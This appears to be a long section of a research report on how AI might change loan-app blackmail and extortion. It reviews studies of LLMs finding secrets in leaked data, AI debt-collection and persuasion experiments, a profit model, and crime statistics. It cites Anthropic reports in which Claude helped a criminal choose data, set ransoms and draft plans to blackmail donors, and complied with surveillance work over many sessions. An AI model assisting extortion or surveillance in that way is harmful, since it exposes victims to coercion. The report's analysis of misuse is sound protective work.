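Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), some of whom work at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argue in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* that language models could remove a limit that has protected ordinary people. A criminal can study one rich victim closely or attack a million people in the same way, but studying a million people closely takes too much labour.

Their main test used the emails of 150 employees of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. The collection holds about half a million messages and has been public for over twenty years. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, each employee's emails and had it describe the employee's relationships. Without being told to look for affairs, it correctly reported that one trader was having an affair with a colleague. It identified one woman as his wife because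 the two discussed groceries and errands, and another as his lover because they flirted and met in secret.

The model had to combine many emails to reach that conclusion, so a keyword search would probably have missed it. For a loan app, the part about the groceries may matter more than the affair, because an operator who shames people through their contacts needs to know which contacts are important. Here a model worked that out from ordinary chat, without the error-prone word searches that some Indian lenders use.

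Language models are also better than older software at finding simpler secrets. A standard tool for spotting leaked data found just over 300 passwords in the emails, and nearly a third of what it flagged was wrong. A language model found over 600, and fewer than 5% of the results it flagged were wrong. The older tool cost $1.50 to run on the whole collection, while the cheapest models cost $60 to $100.

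The gap was far wider in some other languages. Carlini and colleagues translated 1,000 of the documents, half of which contained a password. The older tool found over 300 passwords in English but only 21 in Arabic, Bengali or Mandarin. The language model's count varied by no more than 6% across languages. Most people in the loan-app cases don't write to their families in English, so this result may matter more to them than the one about the affair. But the test used clean translations, and real borrowers often mix two languages in one message and spell both in Roman letters.

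One of the researchers also supplied 540 photos taken with a phone during 2024. A freely available model described each picture, and Claude summarised the descriptions. The models identified family members, with their dates of birth, addresses and professions, and also found the owner's trips and some medical details from a scanned invoice. In another test, a model read 83,741 scanned pages of files on the assassination of John F. Kennedy, some of them handwritten, and correctly found 708 social security numbers, while older software found 142. A model also searched 680 audio recordings from Enron, about 23 hours in all, for up to $15 and found three conversations that clearly incriminated the company.

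### How much of this applies to a borrower's phone?

Finding one affair among 150 people doesn't give a success rate, because nobody knows how many secrets the other 149 had. Claude may also have seen the Enron emails, or articles about them, in training. The photos were a cleaner test, but they belonged to one person, who wouldn't necessarily pay to hide a medical invoice.

False alarms could be a bigger problem for a blackmailer than Carlini and colleagues allow. They argue that a criminal can tolerate errors, since a failed attempt merely earns nothing. But a borrower who receives a threat about an affair that never happened learns that the sender is guessing. In a search of a million pictures from the web, a model flagged 210 as financially sensitive, and only 12 really were. (A private photo gallery should produce a better ratio, since people do photograph their own bank papers.)

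The researchers also assumed that the criminal controls the victim's computer. A loan app gets only what the phone's permissions allow, which is often less revealing. Permission to read text messages doesn't cover WhatsApp, where many borrowers talk to their families, so the text inbox probably holds mostly bank alerts, login codes and advertising. An operator could learn from these how much someone earns and owes, but seldom much about their relationships. An app that copied the photo gallery would get more, including screenshots and pictures saved from chats, though it is unclear how many loan apps do that.

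Cost was a further obstacle in spring 2025. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model that could find the affair reliably, and running it on the whole Enron collection would have cost several thousand dollars. If the total were $3,000, that would be $20 per employee, for roughly 3,300 emails each. Processing a gallery of 5,000 photos would have cost about $50 at one cent per image, the researchers' estimate for their web search. Those are large sums compared with a loan like Sai Aravind's, which was worth about $40.

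Carlini and colleagues expected prices to fall. They note that GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI released in July 2024, was better at spotting passwords than the original GPT-4 of March 2023 and over 100 times cheaper. If the cost of finding the affair has since fallen 100-fold, reading one employee's emails would now cost about 20 cents. This estimate extrapolates from a single comparison, so it could easily be wrong, but even a tenfold fall would bring the cost down to $2, much less than most of the debts in the Indian cases.

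### Models already at work on stolen data

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, in a campaign that may have affected at least 17 organisations within about a month, including health services, emergency services and religious institutions. The criminal stole files and threatened to publish them, rather than locking the victims out of them. Claude helped decide which data to take, analysed the victims' finances to set the ransom, and wrote a tailored note to each victim. Most demands were between $75,000 and $500,000.

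Claude also drew up "profit plans" for the stolen data, and one option was to blackmail individuals who appeared in it. In an example Anthropic reconstructed, the plan was to threaten each of an organisation's biggest donors with exposure of their donations, with a price range per person. Like the third-party contacts of a loan-app borrower, the donors had never dealt with the people who held their data. Anthropic doesn't report whether the criminal contacted any donors or whether any organisation paid, so the plan shows that a model will propose this kind of blackmail, but not that it makes money.

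The same report describes a case closer to reading someone's private phone. A user of a Russian-speaking hacking forum used Claude to profile people from browsing records stolen from their infected computers, sorting the websites each person visited by type.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company shut down between December 2025 and August 2026. Some of the people it describes appear to have worked for governments, but they were looking for the same information a blackmailer would want. In one operation, which the company links to the Chinese state, the operators copied conversations from over 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels. They used Claude to profile Uyghurs in Syria who might give in to pressure because of money trouble, separation from their families or disillusionment. They also noted who still had relatives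 in Xinjiang, the Uyghurs' home region in China.

Another Chinese operation compiled files on Catholic cardinals, Taiwanese church leaders, Tibetan Buddhists and members of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. Each file had a place to record the person's scandals and *zhuashou*, or "grab handles", a Communist Party term for leverage. One office used an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month, work that had once taken many teams of analysts.

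These cases resolve some of the doubts about the Enron test, because the users applied the models to current material in several languages, including group chats. They don't show whether the models were right. Anthropic could see the users' requests and Claude's output, but it generally couldn't see whether the leverage was real or whether anyone used it.

In the 2026 report, criminals who wanted money mostly targeted organisations. Hackers used AI agents to do nearly all the work of stealing records belonging to about 200 customers of one software company. Anthropic suspects these hackers of links to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment not to leak it. A French-speaking activist, working alone and for political reasons, built a tool that an extortionist could use. It was a dark-web search engine for tens of millions of stolen records, including health identity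 numbers, and it let users look up people linked to a political movement by name.

The company says it chose its most notable cases and that they aren't typical. It also sees only its own customers, so its report leaves out criminals who run a freely available model on a private computer. A model of that kind was good enough to describe the 540 photos in Carlini and colleagues' test. The published cases are therefore better evidence of what is possible than of how common it is.

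Loan-app operators may have little reason to look for secrets. Obscene pictures like those that call-centre staff in Lahore and Islamabad allegedly made with AI would frighten almost anyone, and the sender doesn't need to know anything about the victim. A real secret is most useful to a blackmailer when the victim has a lot to lose and could pay far more than a standard demand. If criminals do start searching phones for secrets, they seem more likely to target well-off people than someone who borrowed ₹3,000.

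### AI callers against human callers

The best evidence on using AI to press people to pay comes from lawful debt collection. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied a large Chinese online lender that had used AI callers since 2018. The software sorted each answer from the borrower into one of seven types and replied from a script, in a voice that people could easily tell was synthetic. It stated the debt, usually asked for payment within two hours and warned of the consequences of not paying. One possible warning was that the lender might inform the borrower's "emergency contacts", usually parents and colleagues.

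The lender's rules created a natural experiment. If a borrower who had been late before fell behind again with no more than 300 yuan (about $42) left to repay, the debt normally stayed with the AI callers permanently. Human callers took over larger debts by the sixth day. Someone who owes 299 yuan is much like someone who owes 301, so the researchers could compare repayments just below the threshold with those just above it, a method called regression discontinuity design. They measured the money collected as a share of the overdue balance, counting later payments slightly less because the lender could have lent that money out again in the meantime.

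The second design was a randomised trial with larger debts. Each month the lender picked a random tenth of the borrowers who had fallen behind for the second time. AI callers handled half of them until the fifth day, and then people took over. People handled the other half throughout.

The AI callers collected less in both comparisons. The table shows how far they were behind, in percentage points of the overdue balance.

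| Days past due | Small debts, AI throughout | Larger debts, AI until day 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 9 |
| 30 | 9 | 0.8 |
| 360 | 5 | 0.7 |

The gap on larger debts peaked at 12 percentage points on day 5, when the AI callers had collected about a quarter less than the human callers. It then shrank quickly because people took over from the AI callers. For small debts, the early figure probably understates the AI callers' weakness, since they also made the first calls on most debts just above the 300-yuan line.

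Nearly a year of human calls didn't close the last 0.7 points of the gap left by four days of AI calls. The borrowers who got the AI calls were also 1 to 2 points more likely to miss each of their next 12 monthly payments. Borrowers whose first call came at a weekend or from an inexperienced person caught up within days or a few weeks. Choi and colleagues suspect that contact with a machine particularly damages the relationship, but they can't rule out that an equally ineffective person would do the same.

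To find out why human callers did better than the AI, the researchers looked at the first call each borrower answered. Calls with the AI were 31 seconds shorter on average, though borrowers were no more likely to hang up on it in the first ten seconds. They were also 21 percentage points less likely to promise it that they would pay. Borrowers who promised a person to pay were 25 points more likely to do so that day than those who made no promise. For promises to the AI, the difference was 13 points. The researchers think people feel less bound by a promise to a machine.

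Human callers may have collected more than the AI partly through a lawful form of social pressure. Until April 2022, they called borrowers' emergency contacts much more often than the AI did, and by the fourth day the difference was 19 points. The lender then stopped all calls to contacts before day 5. The AI callers' shortfall by day 4 was 13.3 points before the change and 9.4 points after it. Choi and colleagues conclude that calling contacts is an effective way to collect, which fits Lu and colleagues' experiment better than Liao and colleagues' account of angry borrowers. But the lender had also improved its AI callers in late 2021, which added about 3 points to what they collected in five days and could explain much of the drop in the shortfall.

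Subtracting callers' pay narrowed the gap between the AI and people but didn't reverse it. The AI roughly matched people on small debts after about eight months. On larger debts, it was still behind after a year, by 0.4% of the overdue balance when the researchers gave bigger debts more weight. The calculation leaves out the cost of hiring, training and managing more than 2,000 callers, as well as the cost of developing the software, so it doesn't show whether AI is cheaper overall. The small debts most resemble the loans these apps make, since 300 yuan was worth about as much as the ₹3,000 that Aravind borrowed.

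### Would newer callers do better?

Choi and colleagues' data begin in April 2021, before modern chatbots, and the AI callers in the study couldn't hold an open conversation. If a borrower shouted, or made a complaint that fitted none of the seven categories, the software ended the call.

Pornpichitsuwan, Pachtrachai and Kraisingkorn (2026), in *Following the Flow the Law Requires*, describe a very different caller, which makes debt-collection calls in Thai using a language model small enough for a company to run on its own computers. The researchers trained it on 2,506 conversations so that it could follow collection procedures it had never seen. One legal requirement is to confirm that the person on the line is the debtor before mentioning the debt, which protects borrowers from the kind of exposure that loan apps threaten. Software that can follow whatever procedure its owner supplies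 could presumably follow an abusive one too. The researchers tested whether the caller kept to the rules, which is weak evidence of how much money it would bring in.

Tests of negotiation are no closer to real borrowers. *Everyone is unique* (2026) gives each simulated debtor a personality, and most language models succeeded in less than 75% of its cases. *Debt Collection Negotiations with Large Language Models* (2025) compares models with human negotiators, but the humans were five engineering graduate students and two finance professionals. Nobody in these simulations stood to lose money or risked having a collector call their family.

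An older experiment suggests that sounding human matters a great deal. According to Choi and colleagues, Luo and others found in 2019 that AI callers sold loan renewals as well as skilled salespeople did, but that sales fell by 80% when the AI said at the start of the call that it was an AI. A criminal would have no reason to disclose this. Choi and colleagues expect that people may soon be unable to tell AI callers from human ones, and that they might then treat every caller as a machine, which would make human recovery agents less effective too.

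### Does fear need a human voice?

The human callers in China did well because borrowers felt they had made a promise to a person. Blackmail doesn't need such a promise, because the victim pays out of fear of what a father or a manager might see, whether a person or a machine sends the threat. Choi and colleagues cite research showing that people mind being caught in a moral lapse less when a machine sees it than when a person does. A threat to tell the family avoids this problem because the victim would still be exposed to people. Much of the AI callers' disadvantage could therefore disappear in blackmail.

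Other parts of the study suggest that some of the gap between AI and human callers would remain. Among small borrowers with good credit scores, who perhaps needed only a reminder, the AI callers ended up about 2 points behind people. They did much worse over the long run with poor scorers, who probably found it harder to pay and needed more persuading. Victims of loan apps are more like the second group. They plead, offer part of the money or say they have already paid, and an agent has to decide what to accept. The agent in the BBC's film who suggested selling a house was bargaining, in a vile way. The scripted callers of 2021 could hardly do that, but a modern language model can.

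AI callers can also keep up their pace for longer than people. The lender's human callers eased off later in the year, while its AI callers kept ringing each late borrower nearly twice a day until day 360 and partly caught up. A lawful lender gains a little from this persistence, but in harassment the calls themselves do much of the harm. An operator with software could make 50 calls a day, as Bhumi Sinha's lenders did, and continue for months without paying callers. More calls may not bring in much more money, however. Choi and colleagues found no reliable link between the number of calls a borrower received in a day and the amount repaid, though shorter gaps between calls helped slightly.

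### When the conversation moves to text

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a much more favourable result for AI. It covers four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 typed conversations. In the first, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with either an AI system or a person without being told which, and rated it again.

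The AI systems moved opinions 8.2 points further than ordinary people did and 4.6 points further than elite debaters, four of whom had been world champions. The debaters had picked the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and could win cash prizes of up to £1,000. In a second experiment, 43 of them returned after practising against the AI that had beaten them, but they were still 4.1 points behind.

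The AI's persuasive advantage over coached debaters came from volume, and it vanished when Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed. Without those limits, an AI system sent 294 words per message in under a second, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how far opinions moved better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

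The last experiment involved real money. People talked to an AI system or to a professional fundraiser from a company that had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with people who had chatted about something neutral, those who talked to the AI gave 21 pence more on average, and those who talked to a fundraiser gave 7 pence more. When the researchers offered a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on donations.

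Blackmail through loan apps happens largely over WhatsApp, so text is the right medium to test. The false claims are worrying too, because recovery agents already invent police cases, court dates and extra fees, and a frightened borrower can't quickly check them. But the AI's advantage came from adding facts, and a blackmailer's main claim is short: "I will send this to your mother" doesn't become more frightening with 36 more facts.

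AI probably has less of an advantage on the phone than in text. Nobody can listen to 294 words in a second, and at human speed the AI only matched people. A good AI caller would probably now match a skilled person on the phone but not beat one, which would still be a big change from 2021. This is a guess, because Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test speech.

The stakes differ even more than the medium. Giving away part of a £1 windfall is easy and pleasant, while the man in Nanded paid an average of ₹22,000 at a time to people he hated. Other strong results for AI persuasion also involve small decisions. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), the share of people who chose a sponsored book ranged from 22%, about chance level, to 61%, depending on how the system presented it. The study by Choi and colleagues uses outdated technology, but it is the better guide to whether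 victims will pay because it measured something people didn't want to do.

### Who would still be needed?

Criminals and spies already use language models to help them communicate with their targets. Anthropic found a Telegram bot for romance scammers with more than 10,000 monthly users. It wrote messages for people who didn't speak their victims' language well, and its sellers promoted Claude as the model with high emotional intelligence. The operation against Uyghurs in Syria relied more heavily on a model. Its operator apparently knew no Arabic, but kept up a recruitment effort for several days while Claude drafted messages in the local dialect and translated the replies as they arrived.

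Language has limited loan apps, because their agents have to threaten people in Telugu, Marathi or Urdu. If a language model translated for them, one call centre could threaten borrowers in several countries, and an owner in Hong Kong might not need a call centre where the borrowers live.

Companies that run the models can block some of this work. Claude declined several of the Syrian operator's worst requests, including help with covert interrogation. It was less consistent in other cases, and Anthropic admits that in one surveillance case Claude complied over many sessions without anyone stepping in. Banning a customer also achieves little once they have moved to other software. A consultant used Claude to build a phone-surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service, but the system ran on local models, so closing the consultant's account didn't switch it off.

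In the operations that the company examined in 2026, people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. Anthropic reached a related conclusion from 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It found that skill in coordinating AI systems now distinguishes the most dangerous users better than technical ability does. A loan-app business run the same way would still need managers, developers and people to handle its bank accounts, but far fewer callers.

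Those callers have been the main source of information about the trade, through the BBC's film and the accounts from Mexico. If software made the calls, there would probably be nobody in the office who would go to a journalist. A company that rents out the model could still notice the abuse in its records, as Anthropic did in these cases, but if the operator ran the model on its own computers, nobody outside the operation would see it.

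## Does AI change what these schemes cost and earn?

If software replaced the callers, an operator would save their wages. But wages are only one of the costs, and the number of victims who pay may affect profit more than any of them.

### A rough model of the business

Carlini and colleagues use a simple equation for any attack that criminals make for money. Its value is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of preparing the attack. They treat the criminals' time as a cost too, as if time and money were interchangeable. For a scheme that harvests phones, the profit per victim breaks down further:

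profit = N × [q × R × (1 − m) − a − w − g] − F

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| N | Phones harvested | 10,000 |
| q | Share of owners who pay | 0.30 |
| R | Sum each payer hands over | $100 |
| m | Share lost in moving the money | 0.20 |
| a | Cost of reaching each phone, including unpaid loans | $15 |
| w | Labour per phone | $4 |
| g | Image-making per phone | $0.50 |
| F | Fixed costs, such as the app and the office | $50,000 |

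R leaves out the loan's principal, because the operator only gets that back. The principal of loans that nobody repays goes into a.

These values are invented, and real schemes may look quite different. With these values, the average phone brings in $30, and $24 remains after the cost of moving the money. Each phone costs $19.50, so the operator keeps $4.50 per phone before fixed costs. Ten thousand phones yield $45,000, which is $5,000 less than the fixed costs.

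| Change to the example | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Loss of $5,000 |
| Image-making falls to $0.05 per phone | Loss of $500 |
| Image-making falls to $0.05 and labour halves to $2 | Gain of $19,500 |
| Costs stay the same, but 33% of owners pay | Gain of $19,000 |

Cheaper images barely matter here. Even free images would only let the operator break even, while one more payer in every hundred owners adds $8,000. An image generator therefore helps this operator mainly if its pictures frighten people who would have ignored a cruder fake, and there is little evidence on how many such people exist.

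Replacing the agents could save more, but only if the software collects nearly as much as they do. Replacing every agent for nothing would save $40,000. If the software also collected a quarter less, as the scripted callers in Choi and colleagues' study did in their first five days on larger debts, the scheme would be $25,000 worse off. An agent costs $4 per owner and a payer is worth $80 to the operator, so dropping the agent makes sense only if fewer than five owners in a hundred stop paying as a result.

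The same calculation applies to reading the victim's messages. The Enron test in 2025 cost roughly $20 an inbox. At that price, the operator would need 25 more victims in every 100 to pay in order to cover the cost. At 20 cents an inbox, one more in every 400 would be enough.

AI could increase profits most by raising R, the amount each payer hands over. Suppose a language model finds 500 owners among the 10,000 who could pay $1,000 instead of $100, and 30% of them still pay. That adds $108,000, far more than any of the savings above. Carlini and colleagues expect the same kind of gain for ransomware gangs, who now demand about the same amount from everyone.

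But loan app operators already have some information about what a borrower can afford. The application requires proof of income, and the first payment shows how quickly the victim can raise money. The man in Nanded paid 255 times, and nobody has reported that a model chose the amounts. Many other borrowers could not raise $1,000.

The example is close to breaking even, so small changes look dramatic. An operator who already earned $1 million from the same phones would hardly notice saving $4,500 on pictures. Cheaper tools matter most to operators who are just short of making a profit.

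### What real figures can replace the invented ones?

Few of these values are public. Police statements list laptops and arrests but rarely agents' pay or advertising spending, so w and most of a remain guesses.

There is some evidence on m. The two men accused of arranging about 500 mule accounts for a loan-app group earned under 0.4% of the money that passed through them. Setting m to 0.4% instead of 20% in the example turns the loss of $5,000 into a gain of $53,800, even without AI. This overstates the gain, because the account holders presumably wanted a share, converting money costs something, and banks freeze some accounts. Still, it suggests that 20% may be too high and that moving money was cheap for at least one large group.

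Loan terms are also public. In the Enforcement Directorate's 2024 case, apps kept 20–30% of each loan. If an app approves ₹10,000 and keeps a quarter, it gains ₹2,500 from a borrower who repays in full and loses ₹7,500 on one who repays nothing. It therefore needs three borrowers to repay for each one who defaults just to break even, before paying for calls. At the 12% default rate of the Indian lender that Agarwal and colleagues studied, it would earn an average of ₹1,300 per loan before the cost of calls. That lender screened its applicants, and predatory apps hardly do, so their default rate is probably higher.

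This makes threats more valuable to the lender than the first example implied. When a threat makes a defaulter pay, the lender gains ₹2,500 instead of losing ₹7,500, a difference of ₹10,000. The cost of a picture is trivial by comparison, whether a person or a machine makes it.

In the same case, the group later sent abroad 42% more in repayments than it had brought in to fund loans over five months of 2020. The difference isn't its profit, because it may have lent some repayments out again or paid staff from them first. But the operators were already taking out more than they put in two years before image generators became widely available.

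AI could also lower the fixed costs, F, because a language model can write much of an app's code. Halving F in the example would turn the loss into a gain of $20,000 and cut the number of phones the operator needs to break even from about 11,100 to about 5,600. Smaller countries, or languages with fewer speakers, might then be profitable to target.

Carlini and colleagues found something similar in software. They spent a total of $270 having a model search 200 browser extensions, each with under 1,000 users, for security flaws. It flagged 54 possible flaws, of which 19 were real and three were serious. Few criminals would have paid a person to study programs with so few users. The researchers judged even $270 too much for the likely return at the time. Loan-app developers may have less to gain, since many of their apps already appear to come from a shared kit.

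### Attacks that scale and attacks that don't

Most people are careless about security and most come to no harm, even though security experts used to assume that defenders must block every possible attack because a criminal will find the weakest point. Herley (2010), in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, looks for an explanation in the economics of attacks. Some attacks scale, meaning that their cost hardly depends on how many people they reach, while others need effort for each victim.

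Mass email is the standard example of the first kind. Once the equipment is in place, sending ten million fraudulent emails costs hardly more than sending five million, according to *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*, Threatpost's report on Herley's talk about the paper. An attacker who studies each victim reaches far fewer people, so each must be worth much more than average. According to *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, this requires value to be visible and very concentrated, with a few people worth a lot and most worth little.

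A year later, *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) used pet names to illustrate how an attack that works on one person can lose money when tried on everyone. Some people use a dog's name to protect a bank account, so knowing the name will occasionally open one. But finding out a million dogs' names would cost far more than they are worth.

Loan apps have always combined the two kinds of attack. Harvesting scales almost perfectly, since copying the 10,000th contact list costs next to nothing, but pressing people to pay takes staff, which is why the recovery firm in Pune had 650 employees. The operators kept staff costs down with crude methods, reusing the same insults and the same kind of picture and often messaging the whole contact list.

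Language models blur the distinction, because they make effort per victim cheap without making it free. The dog's name is now one of the easier things to find on a copied phone. Carlini and colleagues worked out when it would pay to search the Enron emails with a model instead of the cheaper, older software. The answer was whenever a password was worth more than 40 cents, or a credit card number more than $4.48, assuming that weeding out false alarms cost nothing. (People email passwords less often now than in 2001, so the thresholds today would be different.)

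Models also help attackers meet Herley's requirement that value be visible. Bank alerts in a text inbox show salaries and balances, and software can rank thousands of phone owners by these amounts. Whether the value is concentrated in few enough owners to make this worthwhile depends on who the victims are.

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), breaks down sextortion, or blackmail over sexual images, by age. Complainants under 20 lost an average of $115, counting those who lost nothing, while those aged 60 or over lost an average of $2,433. The older group made about a tenth of the complaints for which the report gives an age, but suffered a third of the losses.

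An operator with a mixed set of victims would gain a lot from telling these groups apart. Loan-app borrowers are less mixed because the apps attract people who are short of money, so on many phones a model could find at most another small debt.

### Costs that AI leaves alone

*Security, Cybercrime and Scale* argues that many technically possible attacks make no economic sense once one counts the work of choosing targets and turning access into money. A better threat doesn't help an operator who has no phones to harvest data from or no account to receive payment.

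Reaching the phones is the largest cost in the example. If the cost per phone, a, rose by 13%, from $15 to $16.95, it would cancel the $19,500 gain from cheaper images and labour. AI can write advertisements and store descriptions, but the operator still has to pay for the advertising space, and if every operator has equally good advertisements, they will bid up the price of reaching the same borrowers. If Google removed the app after it had reached 5,000 phones, the operator would already have paid the fixed costs, and would lose about $15,000 even with cheap images and half the labour.

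The exception is blackmail that begins with a conversation. In the South Korean video-chat cases, someone had to flirt with the victim before the blackmailers had anything to threaten them with. A chatbot could do much of this work of getting access to the victim's phone.

Lending takes capital, which AI can't supply. Lending ₹7,500 to each of 10,000 borrowers comes to ₹7.5 crore, though an operator who is repaid every week can lend a much smaller sum repeatedly. An operator can avoid the expense by approving loans and never paying them out, as reviewers of RapiPlata and other apps complained, but then loses the borrower's sense of owing something, which many Indian borrowers felt strongly.

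Receiving the money is even harder to automate, because banks want a named person behind each account. In the example, m would only have to rise from 20% to 26.5% to cancel the same $19,500. Banks can also stop some transfers after the victim has sent the money. According to the FBI's *2024 IC3 Annual Report*, its recovery team asked banks to stop transfers worth $848 million in 2024, and the banks froze 66% of that amount. But those were mostly large payments by companies that reported the fraud quickly. A borrower who sends ₹20,000 to hide a picture will seldom report it that quickly.

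Cryptocurrency lets criminals do without some of those accounts. In 2025, 27% of extortion complaints to the FBI involved it, but those complaints accounted for 52% of the losses. Cryptocurrency is less practical when the victim is in rural India and pays by phone from an ordinary bank account, so the operator still needs mule accounts for at least the first step.

Victims also have limited money, and many already repay one app with a loan from another. If AI helps every operator press harder on the same people, an extra payment to one may lead to a default with another. The example treats q and R as if each victim dealt with only one operator, so it probably overstates what operators would gain overall.

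### Is a harvested phone worth more or less?

One view is that AI makes the data harvested from each phone more valuable. Software can identify the owner's mother and manager from ordinary messages, put relatives' faces into deepfakes, and write to each contact in the right language. An agent could then make a series of tailored threats from data that once supported only one crude threat.

AI also makes old data more valuable. Operators may still hold contact lists and selfies that they copied years before these tools existed. They have already paid to reach those phones, so that cost (*a*) drops out of the calculation. With the example's other values and human labour, reusing an old list would break even if 5.6% of owners paid. With cheap images and half the labour, it would break even at 2.6%. Having deleted the app years ago doesn't protect those owners, and neither does a new permission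 rule.

The opposite view is that AI makes harvesting less necessary. A nudify tool can make a fake nude from a profile picture. The same public profile may list the victim's friends, employer and town, so a blackmailer can threaten to write to people the victim knows without taking any data from the phone. The blackmailer then doesn't have to build an app, get it past Google's checks or lend anyone money.

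Some blackmailers work without any data. Wrotham Parish Council's *Action Fraud Alert* (2025) passes on a British warning about emails whose senders claim to have infected the recipient's computer and filmed them visiting adult websites. Reports of these emails rose from 133 in February 2025 to 2,924 in March. The claim is nearly always a bluff, but the emails cost almost nothing to send, so the scheme can be profitable even if only a tiny share of recipients are frightened into paying. Adding an AI-made picture of the recipient would make the bluff more frightening, but the sender would have to search for a photo of each person.

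Both views are partly right because they concern different parts of the phone. The photo gallery used to be a good source of faces, but public pictures are replacing it. It still has some value for its pictures of relatives and any real intimate images.

The contact list is much harder to replace, and the Korean case is the best evidence of this. The blackmailers already had a real sexual recording of the victim, but they still got him to install an app that copied his contacts. They evidently thought the recording was worth much more if they could threaten to send it to people he knew. A public friend list can serve the same purpose for a student in Seoul, but a farm worker who uses a phone mainly for calls is less likely to have one, and such lists rarely identify relationships, such as who the father-in-law is.

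AI adds the most value to private messages, but people with secrets worth thousands of dollars mostly don't install loan apps, so this part of the gain may go to other criminals, such as those who break into email accounts.

### Has extortion become more common?

If AI had made blackmail much more profitable, complaints should have risen after image generators and chatbots spread in 2022 and 2023. No country publishes long-term figures on loan-app blackmail alone, so the closest substitute is data on extortion in general.

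The FBI counts complaints, India's National Crime Records Bureau counts registered cybercrime cases by motive, and police in England and Wales record blackmail offences. ThePrint gives the Indian totals for 2022, and FORCE's *Cybercrime has risen more than 17 per cent in a year* gives those for 2024. For England and Wales, *Record number of blackmail offences in London* (Jack, 2022) gives the figure for the year to March 2022, and Statista's *Blackmail offences in England and Wales 2002-2024* gives the figure for the year to March 2024.

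| Year | Extortion complaints to the FBI | Losses reported to the FBI | Indian cybercrime cases with an extortion motive | Blackmail offences in England and Wales (year to March) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 39,416 | $54.3 million | 3,648 | 22,000 |
| 2023 | 48,223 | $74.8 million | – | – |
| 2024 | 86,415 | $143.2 million | 2,536 | 37,959 |
| 2025 | 89,129 | $122.5 million | – | – |

Complaints to the FBI more than doubled in three years, and about three-quarters of the rise seems to have come in 2024. The 2024 increase may not be real. People in the United Kingdom sent the FBI 102,692 complaints in 2024 and only 4,106 in 2025, and neither year's report explains the drop. Complaints of all kinds that gave no age also fell by about 98,000 between the two years, almost exactly as much as British complaints did, so the British complaints seem to have arrived in bulk without ages.

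Extortion fits this pattern. About 39,000 extortion complaints in 2024 gave no age for the complainant, against 5,000 in 2025. If the whole drop of 34,000 was in British complaints, the rest of the world sent about 52,000 extortion complaints in 2024, and the big rise came in 2025 rather than 2024. Among complainants who gave an age, extortion complaints rose by 79% in 2025 and the money lost by 75%. This reconstruction relies on totals that happen to match, so it could be wrong, but the table's flat last row may not mean that growth has ended.

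A rise in extortion complaints in 2025 is weak evidence that AI is responsible, because reports of most crimes rose that year. Harassment complaints nearly doubled and threats of violence more than tripled, which suggests that people had become more willing to report, or that the FBI had changed how it sorts complaints. Extortion is also a broad category that includes threats of physical harm and prosecution, and it counts emails that bluff about having a recording together with blackmail over real ones. Very few of these complaints probably involve a loan app.

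In India, the country that matters most for loan apps, cybercrime cases with an extortion motive fell by contrast, dropping 30% between 2022 and 2024 while cybercrime cases of all kinds rose by about 55%. Cases with a motive of sexual exploitation also fell, from 3,434 to 3,190.

These figures are poor evidence of a real fall. Only 2.43% of complaints to India's national cybercrime portal became registered cases in 2024, according to the news site BOOM, so a small change in what police choose to register could affect the figures more than any change in crime. Each case is also recorded under one main motive, and an officer could reasonably file a loan-app case with morphed images under fraud, extortion or sexual exploitation. Cyberabad's loan-app cases peaked in 2024, when the national extortion figure was lower than two years before.

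The British series is the longest, and it began rising well before AI could have played a part. Police recorded 1,201 blackmail offences in England and Wales in 2007/08, the lowest figure of that period. The steep growth began in 2014/15, according to Statista, which considers cybercrime the likely cause. Jack reports that the number more than doubled in the two years to 2021/22. Growth then slowed to about 73% over the next two years, while image generators and chatbots were spreading.

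Two police forces in the south-west of England have released later figures. Dorset Police (2026) searched its blackmail records for the word "sextortion" and found 366 from 2023, 247 from 2024 and 231 from 2025, but did not check each one for relevance. Devon and Cornwall Police recorded 458 blackmail victims aged 18 to 25 in 2023/24, then 243 and 248 in the next two years. The number of victims under 18 fell from 240 to 127, then rose to 229.

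Part of that drop may come from the Online Safety Act 2023, which created an offence of sharing, or threatening to share, intimate images. Police may now record some threats under this offence that they would once have recorded as blackmail. End Violence Against Women (2025), a campaign coalition, reports that the new offence and cyberflashing (sending unwanted sexual pictures) added around 13,000 recorded crimes in the year to March 2025. Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) warns that police figures are better indicators of police activity than of trends in crime.

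Reports of sexual blackmail from British children have kept rising. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a charity that works to remove child abuse images from the internet, helps run a service through which under-18s can report sexual images of themselves. IWF's *Children in UK report online sextortion attempts in record numbers* (2026) counts 394 reports of blackmail in 2025, 34% more than in 2024, and IWF's *'Sextortion' Reports Hit Record High Among UK Under 18s* shows that reports in 2026 passed that total before the year ended. But the children in the 2025 count had sent real images of themselves, so the blackmailers didn't need an image generator, though they may have used a chatbot to help persuade the children. When there are only a few hundred reports, the number can also rise quickly just because more schools mention the service.

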